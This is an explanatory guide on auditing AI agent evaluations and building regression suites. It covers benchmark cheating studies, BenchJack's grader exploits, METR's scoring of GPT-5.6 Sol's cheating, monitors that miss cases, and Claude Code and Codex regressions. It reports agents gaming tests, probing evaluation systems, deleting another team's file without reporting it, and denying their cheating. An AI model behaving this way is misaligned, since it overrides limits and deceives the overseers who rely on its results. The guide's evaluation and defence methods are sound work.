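Even under the strictest set of instructions, eight models passed at least one puzzle by cheating. Runs with web cheating fell from 161 to 25, but runs in which the agent searched its own test machine for the answer rose from 15 to 20. In seven runs, the agent mentioned the ban in its reasoning and then cheated.

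AISI used an automated monitor to search for cheating in its own hacking evaluations and found that every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat. The monitor misses cases, so AISI presents its cheating rates as lower bounds. In one evaluation, where a setup error had made the task impossible, the agent ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. Neither AISI nor Kouremetis and colleagues found a clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat.

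The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of newer models, in December 2026. Each model's score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Of the 20 models, GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, while Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen 18.6%. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, at 62.8%, and that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. That interval is too wide to separate Claude Opus 5.5 reliably from Gemini 4 Neon, but the gap between the lowest and highest rates is far too large to be chance. Gray Swan says it pays for these public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

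Gray Swan counts more than searching for answers as cheating. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

The rates from these studies can't be compared directly. Without instructions, Anthropic's models tried to cheat on 44.2% of the Dreadnode puzzles, a higher rate than any other developer's models. Yet in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, where agents had no internet access, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an exploit rate of 0%, the lowest of 13 models. The two studies tested different models and gave them different opportunities to cheat. A low rate is evidence about one model with particular instructions on a particular test, so a team can't assume that the same model will behave as well in its own evaluation.

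### Scores without any work

Another way to examine a test is to try to break it. In April 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, announced that they had built an agent that exploited eight well-known agent benchmarks without solving a single task. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the agent scored at or near 100% on six of them, about 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld.

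The team's May paper, *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), describes BenchJack, a tool that directs a coding agent to attack a benchmark. The agent first studies how the benchmark works and where the grader relies on something that a tested agent could change. It then lists the flaws and writes a program that exploits them. The program must run through the benchmark's official entry point and use only information and actions available to a model under test. Across ten benchmarks, BenchJack reported 219 flaws, and its programs reached near-perfect scores on nine of the ten.

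A few basic design decisions caused most of the problems. On several benchmarks, the agent and the grader share an environment, or the grader relies on output that the agent can alter. For example, SWE-bench Verified runs its tests in an environment that contains the agent's changes, and some of those changes can affect the reported results. A flaw of this kind makes almost every task in the benchmark exploitable.

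Wang and colleagues also had a coding agent repair the benchmarks. The repairs stopped nearly all of the original exploits, but a second BenchJack attack found new ones. The first round of repairs cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half on only four benchmarks, which separated the agent from the grader better than the others. Three rounds brought that share below 10% on all four and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. The researchers conclude that the other benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, need design changes.

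BenchJack had instructions to maximise the score without doing the work, so these results show what the benchmarks allow, not what agents usually do. An evaluator could reasonably object that such flaws don't matter if the agents under test don't exploit them. CAISI found only seven successful cases of cheating in its SWE-bench Verified logs, though BenchJack could defeat that benchmark almost completely. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) accept part of this objection, agreeing that an exposed answer doesn't invalidate a run if the agent never uses it.

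That is a good reason to trust an old score whose transcripts someone has checked, but a weak reason to keep using the test. The next model may behave differently, and the Dreadnode results show that changing a few sentences in the instructions can change how the same model behaves. A team that tries many versions of an agent and keeps the one with the highest score may also unintentionally select a version because it cheats. Wang and colleagues argue that checking transcripts afterwards is expensive and unreliable, and that benchmarks should be secure by design.

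Stricter isolation can make a test less realistic. Many agents need the internet for legitimate work, and CAISI had allowed access on SWE-bench Verified so that agents could install the software their tasks required. A stored copy of that software would have let them do so without giving them access to later repairs. If the team wants to know whether the agent takes shortcuts when they are available, it can include them deliberately in a separate test and keep them out of the capability test.

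### One model with three time horizons

How a team scores cheating can matter more than anything else about a result. In June 2026, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under an agreement that let OpenAI review the report before publication. METR measures a model's *50% time horizon*. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains this as how long people take to do tasks that an agent can complete half the time. The horizon doesn't measure how long the agent runs. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

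METR detected a higher cheating rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended on what METR did with such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
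|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

In a smaller invented example, an agent makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 16 hours. It completes three properly, fails two and passes five by cheating. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 60% if the team excludes the cheating attempts, leaving three successes out of five. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate crosses 50%, so it is below 16 hours if cheating counts as failure and above 16 hours under either of the other two rules.

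If the agent's success rate is still above 50% on the longest tasks in the set, the evaluator has to estimate the task length at which it would fall to 50% without having tested tasks that long. Counting cheating as success can therefore raise the estimate a lot. METR considers 270 hours well beyond the range its tasks can measure reliably.

Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all of METR's data for several informative long tasks, and the upper end of the interval became nearly 900 times the lower end. Leaving them out also treats the remaining attempts as representative. If an agent cheats mainly on tasks it cannot do, removing those attempts makes the agent look more capable than it is.

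METR normally counts cheating as failure. This works for measuring how often the agent does the work as asked, because a user who wanted a working program doesn't get one when the agent cheats. It can understate what the model is able to do, as Opus 4.8's results on the Dreadnode puzzles show. Counting cheating as success measures neither of these, because it credits the agent with work it may not be able to do.

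METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models in software and research work. A press release that quoted only one figure could have made the model look ordinary or extraordinary, depending on which figure it chose.

### Audit the score

An audit starts before the first trial, when the shop separates the agent from the grader. After each trial, the shop should copy the final database to a machine that the agent cannot reach and run the grader there. It should also keep the expected results and the simulated customer's script on that machine. The grader should treat everything the agent wrote as data and not run it as a program, unless the test requires running the agent's code, as in software repair. In that case, the grader can run the code in a closed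 environment and record the results outside it.

The agent should not be able to read other trials either. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six models and 20,111 agents that could see a record of their teammates' work. Of the agents that saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated. After an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still did. On a new problem with an empty record, the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% among agents that had seen no earlier work. A team whose agents keep shared notes should therefore start each trial without those notes, because one agent's trick could affect hundreds of later results.

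The team also has to decide what counts as cheating before it sees the scores. Otherwise it can choose whichever rule favours its agent. The rule should cover borderline actions. Kouremetis and colleagues, for example, allowed agents to search for a general hacking technique but not for the competition's name together with the word "writeup". For the refund agent, the rule could allow any lookup in the customer's records and forbid access to the expected results. The rule should also state how to score a run in which the agent tries to cheat, fails and then does the task properly. The agent's instructions should contain the same rule, so that violations are unambiguous.

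After the trials, people read a sample of the transcripts. The sample should include some randomly chosen passes and any pass that looks suspicious, such as a very quick solution to a hard task. It should also include some failures, since a shortcut that failed this time might work after a small change to the test. For each suspected case, Shao and colleagues require evidence in the saved records that the test exposed a shortcut, that the agent used it, and that the grader gave credit for the result. An agent that opens a hidden file but doesn't use its contents has not inflated its score.

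A team with thousands of transcripts needs an automated monitor. An LLM judge can do much of the monitoring, and *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found one highly effective at detecting clear cases of cheating in programming tasks. Long transcripts are harder to judge. Kouremetis and colleagues noticed that their judge missed cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages, so they added a program that searched for suspicious commands and phrases. The judge then reviewed any case where the program had found something the judge had missed, and a person settled the remaining disagreements.

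Asking the agent whether it cheated is not a reliable way to find out. In AISI's experiments, models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either.

The number of cases a monitor finds means little without an estimate of how many it misses. Suppose a monitor flags 60 of 1,000 passing transcripts, and people confirm that 48 of them show cheating. They then read 100 randomly chosen transcripts from the 940 it did not flag and find two more cases. That suggests the monitor missed about 19 cases, so it caught 48 of about 67, or 72%. But the exact 95% interval for two cases in 100 is 0.2% to 7.0%, or about two to 66 missed cases. Even if the readers had found none, the upper limit would still be about 28 missed cases by the rule of three.

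Teams can also test a monitor on transcripts where they already know the agent cheated. AISI did this with examples its staff had found by hand, though a monitor may do better on cases that people also notice easily. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids this problem by planting shortcuts in the tasks that leave a detectable trace whenever an agent uses them. Evaluators can then count the cheating without a judge and check what a monitor would have missed. The count is reliable only for the planted shortcuts, and an agent may find others.

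Finally, the team reports the score under each rule. Suppose the shop finds that version B read the expected result in four of its 76 passes, all on tasks that version A failed without cheating:

| Treatment of the four tasks | Version A | Version B | B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count B's passes as successes | 70% | 76% | 6 points |
| Count B's passes as failures | 70% | 72% | 2 points |
| Leave out the four tasks for both versions | 72.9% | 75.0% | 2.1 points |

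Four transcripts account for most of B's lead. The shop can learn more by removing the expected results from the database and running both versions again. Shao and colleagues call the difference between the score with a shortcut and the score without it the *Mislead gap*:

G = S_exploit − S_intended

In their own paired comparisons, this gap ranged from 0.45 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. If version B passes all four tasks again after the shop removes the answers, the gap is 0 and the cheating did not inflate its score. If it fails all four, the gap is 1 and B earned none of those passes. The shop should repeat these trials several times, since version B could pass or fail a task by luck.

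## Build a regression suite and set its pass rule

The audit covered the hard tasks, where version B leads. The shop uses its regression suite to check whether B still handles the ordinary refunds that version A handles every day. The agent should pass every task in the suite, but even an unchanged agent fails a few in most runs. The team therefore needs a rule for telling chance failures from real regressions, and it has to choose that rule before it sees B's results.

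### Collect the cases

Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, recommends a compact, frozen suite that covers core workflows and past failures. For the shop, the core workflows include a plain refund, a refusal on day forty and a failed identity check. Anthropic suggests starting with the checks staff already run by hand before each release, then adding past failures in order of their effect on customers. The team adds each failure to the suite after fixing it and confirming that the agent passes. Zhou likewise turns attacks that succeeded in red-team exercises into permanent tests.

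Other cases come from the capability evaluation. Anthropic describes tasks with high pass rates as "graduating" to the regression suite, where they test whether the agent can still reliably do what it once struggled to do. Capability scores from before and after such a move aren't comparable, because the set of tasks has changed. If the shop moved 40 of its 100 capability tasks, all of which version B always passes, B's score would fall from 76% to 60% (36 of 60) even though the agent is the same.

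Huo and colleagues point out that there is no accepted standard for when such a suite covers enough. As a practical substitute, *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) proposes that the team write down every rule the agent must follow, give each a permanent number, and have a program check that every rule has at least one test situation and one automated grader. The rules should include what the agent does when information is missing. For example, if the order lookup times out, the agent should not tell the customer that there is no such order, because it doesn't know whether the order exists.

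Graders that accept any correct path matter even more in a regression suite than in a capability evaluation, because a new version often does the same work in a different order. The team has to use the same graders for both versions. If it corrects a grader, it should regrade the old version's saved trials before comparing the two.

### Why promoted tasks start to fail

If the shop admits every task that the agent passes three times in a row, the suite will include some unreliable tasks that passed by luck, and its score can fall on the next run even though the agent is no worse. Suppose the shop has 120 candidates, and version A always passes 60 of them and has an 80% chance of passing each of the other 60. All the reliable tasks survive the three runs, and so do about 31 of the unreliable ones, since 0.8³ is 51%. When the shop runs version A on these 91 tasks again, the agent passes about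 85 of them, or 93%, down from 100% in the runs used to select them.

A stricter entry rule reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. If a task must pass ten times in a row to enter the suite, about six unreliable tasks still get in, and the next run averages 98%.

The baseline must therefore come from new trials that played no part in choosing the tasks. Suppose the shop settles on its 60 tasks, runs version A ten more times on each, and gets 588 passes out of 600, for a baseline of 98%. The ten runs also help find unreliable tasks, because an agent that passes a task 80% of the time has an 89% chance of failing it at least once in ten runs. The team can then repair the task if it is faulty, or return it to the capability set until the agent improves. Deleting it would hide a weakness that customers will still encounter.

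The team should store the baseline with the versions of the model, instructions, tools, tasks and graders that produced it. Zhou reruns the suite whenever the model version, the instructions, the document search or a large part of the documents changes. Anthropic notes that the same runs provide a baseline for speed and cost per task.

### False alarms and missed regressions

Even with a sound baseline, a rule that allows no failures works badly. If the agent passes each of 60 tasks 98% of the time, it passes all of them in only 30% of runs (0.98⁶⁰). The rule would stop an unchanged agent in the other 70%, and a team that sees this many false alarms will soon ignore them.

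A common remedy is to run each task three times and require at least two passes. An unchanged agent then fails a given task 0.12% of the time, so the chance of a false alarm over 60 tasks falls to about 7%. But if the agent's success rate on one task has fallen to 60%, the two-in-three rule detects the drop only 35% of the time, compared with 40% for a single run, despite using three times as many trials. The rule detects a regression more often than a single run only if the agent now fails the task more than half the time. If the success rate has fallen to 20%, for example, the rule detects the drop 90% of the time, compared with 80% for a single run.

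The following table compares more rules for the same 60 tasks. Under the two rules with reruns, the team reruns a failed task ten times and raises the alarm if at least two of the ten reruns fail.

| Rule | Trials | False alarm, agent unchanged | Catches one task that fell to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run, no failures allowed | 60 | 70% | 40% |
| Three runs, two passes required | 180 | 7% | 35% |
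| Three runs, no failures allowed | 180 | 97% | 78% |
| One run, then reruns of failed tasks | About 72 | 2% | 38% |
| Three runs, then reruns of tasks that failed at least once | About 215 | 6% | 75% |
| Ten runs, eight passes required | 600 | 5% | 83% |

Rerunning only the failed tasks is the most efficient option, because the extra trials go to tasks whose results are in doubt. Running each task three times and then rerunning the failed ones detects the weakened task about twice as often as the two-in-three rule, with a similar false alarm rate and only about 35 more trials.

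These false-alarm rates apply only if the agent is equally reliable on every task. Suppose the 2% of failures comes entirely from six tasks that the agent passes 80% of the time. The average pass rate is still 98%, but the two-in-three rule now gives a false alarm 48% of the time instead of 7%. A team will have this problem if its suite includes tasks that the agent first passed by luck, and the average baseline pass rate won't reveal it.

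A much worse practice is to rerun a failed task until it passes. If one success in three tries counts as a pass, a task that the agent now fails 80% of the time will still pass almost half the time.

### Version B's three failures

Version B failed three of the 60 tasks in a single run. If version A's success rate is 98% on each task, A would fail three or more about 12% of the time, so the result is weak evidence that B is worse. If the shop had added each task to the suite after three straight passes and never recorded a baseline, about 20 of the 60 could be tasks that A passes only 80% of the time. A would then fail three or more tasks in about 80% of runs, and B's three failures would be slightly fewer than expected from A.

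The shop should run each of the three failed tasks ten more times on both versions, for a total of 60 trials. It should not count the original failures, since it chose these tasks because B failed them. A task with a 98% success rate fails two or more of ten trials only 1.6% of the time, while a task that has fallen to 60% does so 95% of the time. If A fails a task as often as B, the fault predates B, and keeping A would not protect customers from it.

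Someone should also read the three transcripts before the reruns, because a double payment in any of them is a serious fault even if all ten reruns succeed.

Reruns won't reveal regressions in tasks that B happened to pass, so the shop needs to run the whole suite more times to find those. It can compare the versions across all tasks with the paired methods it used on the capability set, but a modest decline in one kind of request can be too small to notice in the total.

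### Group the cases into slices

A *slice* is a group of related tasks that the team scores together. The shop might have six slices of ten tasks each, including one for plain refunds, one for refusals and one for identity checks. Suppose a change to the instructions lowers the agent's success rate from 98% to 80% on every refusal task. With three runs per task, the team has a 67% chance of flagging at least one of these tasks under the two-in-three rule. If it instead flags the slice when at least four of its 30 trials fail, the chance of catching the drop rises to 88%. The chance of a false alarm across all six slices is also lower, at about 2% compared with 7%. However, the slice rule is poor at finding a fault in a single task, so the team needs both rules.

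Sorting by policy rule is easy for 60 refund tasks, but harder for hundreds of software repairs. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) automates the sorting. It uses the old version's logs to calculate ten measures of how the agent worked on each task, such as the share of steps it spent testing and how far it concentrated its edits on one file. A search program then tries many ways of dividing the tasks into slices, looking for slices in which the agent worked in similar ways and either passed nearly all the tasks or failed nearly all of them. It also keeps the slices small, with five to 19 tasks each in the study, so that a bad result points to a specific problem.

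Muse and colleagues tested the method on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified with four real changes to a software-repair agent:

| Change | Tasks solved before | Tasks solved after | Slices that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral Small 2 replaced by Kimi K2 Thinking | 56.4% | 63.4% | 13 of 52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced by Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.4% | 76.8% | 7 of 52 |
| New instructions for submitting work | 56.4% | 50.6% | 28 of 52 |
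| Text commands replaced by tool calls | 37.8% | 62.4% | 12 of 60 |

The overall score rose in three of the four cases, but between 7 and 13 slices got worse each time. A team that looked only at the overall score would have missed these declines.

Some of the declines are probably noise. The study counts a slice as worse if its failure rate rises at all, so one extra failure is enough. The slices also have the same selection effect as promoted tasks, because the search grouped tasks that the old version had passed in one run, and a perfect score can only stay the same or get worse. If the agent passes each of six such tasks 95% of the time, rerunning it unchanged would make the slice look worse 26% of the time. Muse and colleagues compared each new version with a single run of the old one. They set the temperature to zero, but that doesn't remove run noise.

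The second half of the method reduces the number of trials. The team runs between one and four tasks from each slice on the new version, and a program uses the results and logs to predict which slices have got worse and ranks those first for investigation. On a measure of how early the affected slices appear in the list, this ranking scored 8% to 34% better than a random order with one task per slice, and 37% to 46% better with four. These figures come from the best of 12 variants for each change, so they overstate the method's performance. With 52 slices, running four tasks from each takes 208 trials instead of 500, which is a worthwhile saving when each trial is a long software repair. The shop has only 60 tasks, so it can run them all.

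### Verdicts with a third option

A rule that allows only "pass" and "fail" forces a decision even when the evidence is weak. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) adds a third verdict, "inconclusive". The team sets a minimum success rate, runs the agent repeatedly and calculates a Wilson interval for the success rate. The verdict is a pass if the whole interval is at or above the minimum, a fail if the whole interval is below it, and inconclusive otherwise.

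Suppose the minimum success rate is 85% and the agent succeeds in 90% of trials. The interval starts at 79% with 50 trials and 83% with 100, so both results are inconclusive. With 200 trials it starts just above 85%, and the agent passes.

Bhardwaj uses a different rule for comparing a new version with a baseline. The new version fails if its drop in performance is statistically significant and at least as large as a margin chosen beforehand. It passes only if the drop is not significant and the test had enough power to detect a drop the size of the margin. A small test that finds no significant drop is therefore inconclusive, so a team can't pass its agent by running too few tests.

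One failed test case blocks the release. If no case fails but at least one is inconclusive, a person reviews the release. It goes out automatically only if every case passes and the tests have exercised enough of the agent's tools and behaviour. Bhardwaj sends inconclusive results to a person because teams may reasonably accept some of them, and letting every one block a release would stop too many releases.

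This scheme is expensive to apply to single tasks. To show that the agent passes a task at least 95% of the time, the shop would need 73 straight passes, or 4,380 trials for the whole suite. Bhardwaj estimates that 50 cases with 100 trials each would cost between $25,000 and $75,000 if a complex run costs $5 to $15. With fewer trials, nearly every release would go to a human reviewer. The scheme is more practical for slices. If all thirty trials of a ten-task slice pass, the interval starts at 89%, which is enough to meet a minimum of 85%.

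A *sequential test* can also reduce the number of trials needed. After each trial, it compares how well the results so far fit an acceptable success rate and an unacceptable one, and it stops once the evidence clearly favours one. Telling a 90% success rate from 80%, with error rates of 5% and 10%, takes about 54 trials on average, roughly half as many as a fixed-size test.

Bhardwaj ran 7,605 trials across five models and three simple scenarios for $227. Sequential testing stopped after 22 trials instead of 100. But the agents passed every trial, and a sequential test stops quickly when there are no failures, so the experiments don't show how well sequential testing detects a decline.

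The same caution applies to the paper's claim that behavioural fingerprinting had 86% power while pass/fail testing had 0%. A fingerprint is a list of numbers describing a run, such as which tools the agent used, how many steps it took and how long its answer was. Success rates stayed at 100% throughout, so there was no drop for pass/fail testing to detect. Fingerprinting detected differences in how the agents worked, which may have been harmless. Tests with deliberately damaged agents were still in preparation. A team could use fingerprinting to decide which transcripts to read, but blocking a release because the agent writes longer answers would repeat the problem of overly strict graders.

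Bhardwaj also reports savings of 100% from analysing recorded runs instead of making new ones. This method can check past behaviour against a rule but, as Bhardwaj acknowledges, it can't show whether a new version has regressed, because that version has no recorded runs yet.

### A hard gate for critical cases

A *release gate* is a rule for deciding from test results whether to release a system. Zhou warns that without such rules, even well-designed tests may not influence what a company does. A hard gate blocks the release after a single failure, while a statistical gate blocks it only if there are more failures than chance would explain.

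A hard gate is useful because averages can hide rare, serious failures. Song gives the example of a release that raises accuracy from 86% to 91% but adds a 4% regression on a compliance rule, such as one against leaking personal data. This release would pass on a combined score. Song therefore requires the agent to follow safety rules in every trial, and sets a pass^k target of 95% for rules about quality. With five trials per task, an agent that passes each trial 98% of the time would miss the 95% target, because its pass^5 is only about 90%. Song illustrates the method with constructed examples and has not tested it in a controlled experiment.

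Some practical evidence supports separate thresholds. Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, followed a marketing assistant through 38 test runs and more than 20 internal releases. Its gate measured task success, memory of earlier turns, speed, safety and whether answers cited evidence. The gate released a version if it met all five thresholds, rejected it if any measure fell below 70% of its threshold, and sent smaller shortfalls to the engineers. It rejected two versions, both because too few answers cited evidence. Without that measure, it would have released both.

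Maiorano set the thresholds from earlier runs, which prevented the team from adjusting them to suit a new release. But they were loose. Task success had normally been 92% to 95%, and the threshold was 80%, so the agent could get more than ten points worse and still pass. The safety threshold of 95% allowed one failure in twenty. This is one developer's account of one system, with no independent check on whether the released versions were sound.

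A hard gate gets stricter as the number of trials increases. An agent that breaks a critical rule in 1% of trials gets through ten trials without a failure 90% of the time, but through 100 trials only 37% of the time. Unless the number of trials is fixed in advance, a team can improve its chance of passing by testing less. If the team adds minor cases to the hard gate, false alarms return and people start to override it.

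The shop could keep the hard gate for eight tasks where a failure would mean paying twice, paying the wrong person, or acting without an identity check or the customer's confirmation. These tasks also stay in their slices. The whole rule might look like this:

| Tasks | Trials of version B | What blocks the release |
|---|---|---|
| Eight critical tasks | 20 per task | Any failure |
| Six slices of ten tasks | 3 per task | Four or more failures in a slice |
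| Any task that failed at least once in its three runs | 10 more | Two or more failures in the ten |

If the agent is unchanged and passes each task 98% of the time, the last two rows together will block it at most about 7% of the time. The critical tasks need a much higher success rate. At 98%, the agent would almost always fail at least once in 160 trials, and the shop shouldn't treat such a failure as a false alarm. An agent that pays customers twice in 2% of trials needs fixing even if the previous version did the same.

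The shop also has to decide how to score a trial when the grader can't reach a verdict. Song counts the trial as a failure for safety rules, but for quality rules leaves it out of the score and reports it separately. This is sensible because a possible double payment should hold up a release even when the record is unclear, while uncertainty about whether a reply was polite should not.

After twenty runs without a failure, a failure rate of up to 14% is still plausible for that task. No practical number of trials will show that an agent never pays twice. Song recommends enforcing such prohibitions outside the model, and the shop can do this by making the refund tool reject a second payment for the same item. The regression test can then check that the tool rejects it. The tool is ordinary software, so it gives the same result every time.

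## Keep the regression suite useful after the agent changes

A regression suite covers only the situations its authors thought of, and only the build of the agent they run it on. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, describes three changes that the company released after internal testing and that made Claude Code, its programming agent, worse for some users.

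### Three regressions in Claude Code

On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort, a setting for how long the model reasons, from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. Internal tests had shown slightly lower quality at medium effort and much shorter waits on most tasks, which Anthropic considered a good trade. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on the default, and on April 7 the company reversed the change.

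On March 26, Anthropic changed Claude Code to make it cheaper to resume a session that had been idle for over an hour. The harness was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, when the user came back. Because of a bug, it kept deleting reasoning on every later turn, so the model continued working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users found that Claude Code was forgetful, repeated itself and made odd choices of tools. The change had passed code reviews, several kinds of automated test and everyday use by staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce. One of them changed how the program displayed reasoning, which hid the bug in most sessions, even when staff tested the public build. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on April 10.

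On April 16, Anthropic changed the agent's standing instructions to limit it to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had found no regression. While investigating the complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the instructions to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the limit on April 20.

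The changes affected different users at different times, so the complaints at first looked like ordinary variation. Internal tests did detect the loss of quality at medium effort, which Anthropic accepted, so InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* is not quite right to conclude that internal evaluations caught none of the three problems. It also concludes that the suite was "too narrow" to detect a 3% drop. The deletion bug occurred only in a state that few test tasks reach, and many staff were using builds that differed from the public one.

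The length limit suggests a gap in coverage, since a broader set of evaluations found what the original set had missed. But Anthropic gives no task counts, run counts or margins of error, so the original set may also have been too small. The remedy is new tasks if the set lacked the right kind, or more trials if it had the right tasks but ran them too few times. As with the shop's versions A and B, detecting a three-point change can take more than 1,700 tasks. The 3% drop could also be partly luck, because Anthropic tested several lines on several evaluations, although the same drop in two models makes that less likely.

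### Test the agent that customers use

*Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) adds new or changed tools to Zhou's list of changes that call for rerunning the suite. If a team changes the model and the instructions together, a drop in performance could come from either. *AI Assurance* (2026) therefore advises testing the new model with the old instructions first, then changing the instructions in a separate run. The old instructions may suit the old model better, so a poor result in the first run is a reason to investigate, but not necessarily to reject the new model.

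The suite should also run on a schedule, because an agent can get worse even when its developers have changed nothing. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three infrastructure faults from August and September 2025. One sent some requests to the wrong type of server, another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the third, in a compiler, sometimes removed the most likely next word from consideration. The routing fault affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4 at first and 16% in the worst hour. Even if every misrouted request had failed, the score of a suite that makes one request per task would at first have dropped by less than one percentage point.

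Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company acknowledged that it had "relied too heavily on noisy evaluations". By the time it published its account, it had developed more sensitive ones and planned to run evaluations continuously on its production systems.

OpenAI investigated similar complaints about Codex, its programming agent. Tibo (2025) reports in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that all staff moved to the same setup as customers, and that engineers removed more than 60 feature flags (switches that turn parts of a program on or off). They reran evaluations on releases since version 0.40, on two months of changes to the instructions, and on each type of hardware. Some older machines performed slightly worse, so OpenAI took them out of service. The team found several small problems but no single large one.

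One fault outlasted that investigation. Fitch, a user, reports in *Ghost in the Codex Machine* that Codex removed settings that tell other programs where to find their software libraries. Programs it launched still worked, but one numerical test ran 11 times slower. The fault appeared only in release builds on computers with certain setups. It shipped in October 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in January 2026 after Fitch traced the cause. A suite that recorded only passes and failures could have missed it even on an affected computer.

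The shop should therefore run its suite on the release build, with the same settings as the live agent, and record the time per task. Only the database and payment service should be test copies. Shortcuts can make the tested agent differ from the live one. For example, Anthropic warns in an online academy lesson against a Claude Code option that makes test runs start faster but skips the instruction files the suite is supposed to test.

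### Remove one line at a time

Removing a part of a system to measure its effect is called *ablation*. The academy lesson gives an example of an instruction that looks redundant but isn't. An insurer tells its programming agent not to log the contents of requests and responses, which may include personal data. Someone deletes this instruction to shorten the file, because other safeguards already keep fields marked as personal out of the logs. The agent then logs a whole response, including an unmarked field with a customer's name and phone number. One of the task's five checks fails, and the team restores the instruction before the change goes live.

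If the shop tests 40 lines this way, about two will appear to matter by chance at the usual 5% threshold. The shop should run new trials on any line that appears to matter before acting on the result.

Single-line ablation can also miss effects that depend on several lines. If two lines require the agent to confirm before paying a refund, removing either one may change nothing, even though removing both leads to unconfirmed refunds. Anthropic's length limit caused harm in combination with other changes to the instructions.

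### Roll out gradually and collect the failures

Some faults appear only with real customers. In a gradual rollout, the shop gives version B to a small share of them and waits before extending it to the rest. If 50 customers a day use version B and a fault affects 1% of conversations, it has a 39% chance of appearing on the first day and a 97% chance of appearing within a week. After the Claude Code regressions, Anthropic promised gradual rollouts, waiting periods and broader evaluations for any change that might reduce the model's intelligence.

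A limited release helps only if someone can recognise the fault. In 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o too agreeable. The update's evaluations had generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it beforehand seemed to like it.

Production monitoring has the same difficulty, because live conversations have no reference answers to check against. Anthropic recommends reading a sample of transcripts every week and sorting through user feedback continuously. Some checks can also be automated. For example, the shop could search for conversations where the closing message reports a refund but the database contains none, which would find false successes without anyone writing a task first.

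Before a failure found in monitoring can become a test, someone has to decide what the agent should have done. The academy lesson gives this job to the team that owned the incident. It suggests tracking how long the job takes and comparing the number of regressions that tests catch with the number that reach production.

The new test has to recreate the conditions of the failure. For the Claude Code bug, it has to run several turns after the idle hour, because deleting the old reasoning once was intended and a single turn would not reveal the bug. It then has to check that the model still receives the reasoning it produced since the break. The test can move a simulated clock forward instead of waiting an hour, and it can use prepared text in place of a model because it tests only the harness. The shop could add a test in which a customer passes the identity check, leaves for two hours and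 then confirms the refund.

### Replay a recorded failure

Running an agent again may not reproduce an incident, so *Chronicle* records the original run at its *boundaries*, the points where the agent calls a model or tool or chooses its next step. Developers mark these points in the code, and Chronicle saves the input, output and details such as the model version each time the agent reaches one.

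In a full replay, every boundary returns its saved output, so the run repeats without calling the model. In a *cut-point replay*, developers run some boundaries live with new code, while the rest return their saved outputs. One of the replay tool's six test incidents is a refund whose amount came from the order number. To test a fix, the replay sends the model's original refund request to the new refund tool, which runs live and now has a maximum amount. The test passes if the refund tool blocks the payment. The model's next step also runs live because it depends on the refund tool's new response.

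On all six incidents, the cut-point test failed the faulty code and passed both the fixed code and a harmless edit. A comparison test that replayed every boundary failed all three versions, because it returned the saved unsafe result each time instead of running the tool.

Chronicle's developers also made 192 small changes to the fixed tools, such as altering a comparison or a constant, to see which ones the tests would detect. The tests detected 51. Of the other 141, 110 could not affect the result with the recorded input, and 31 altered only details that the test deliberately ignored. None of the undetected changes let the recorded unsafe action through. But each recording tests only one input, so the shop would need extra tests with amounts just above and below its maximum.

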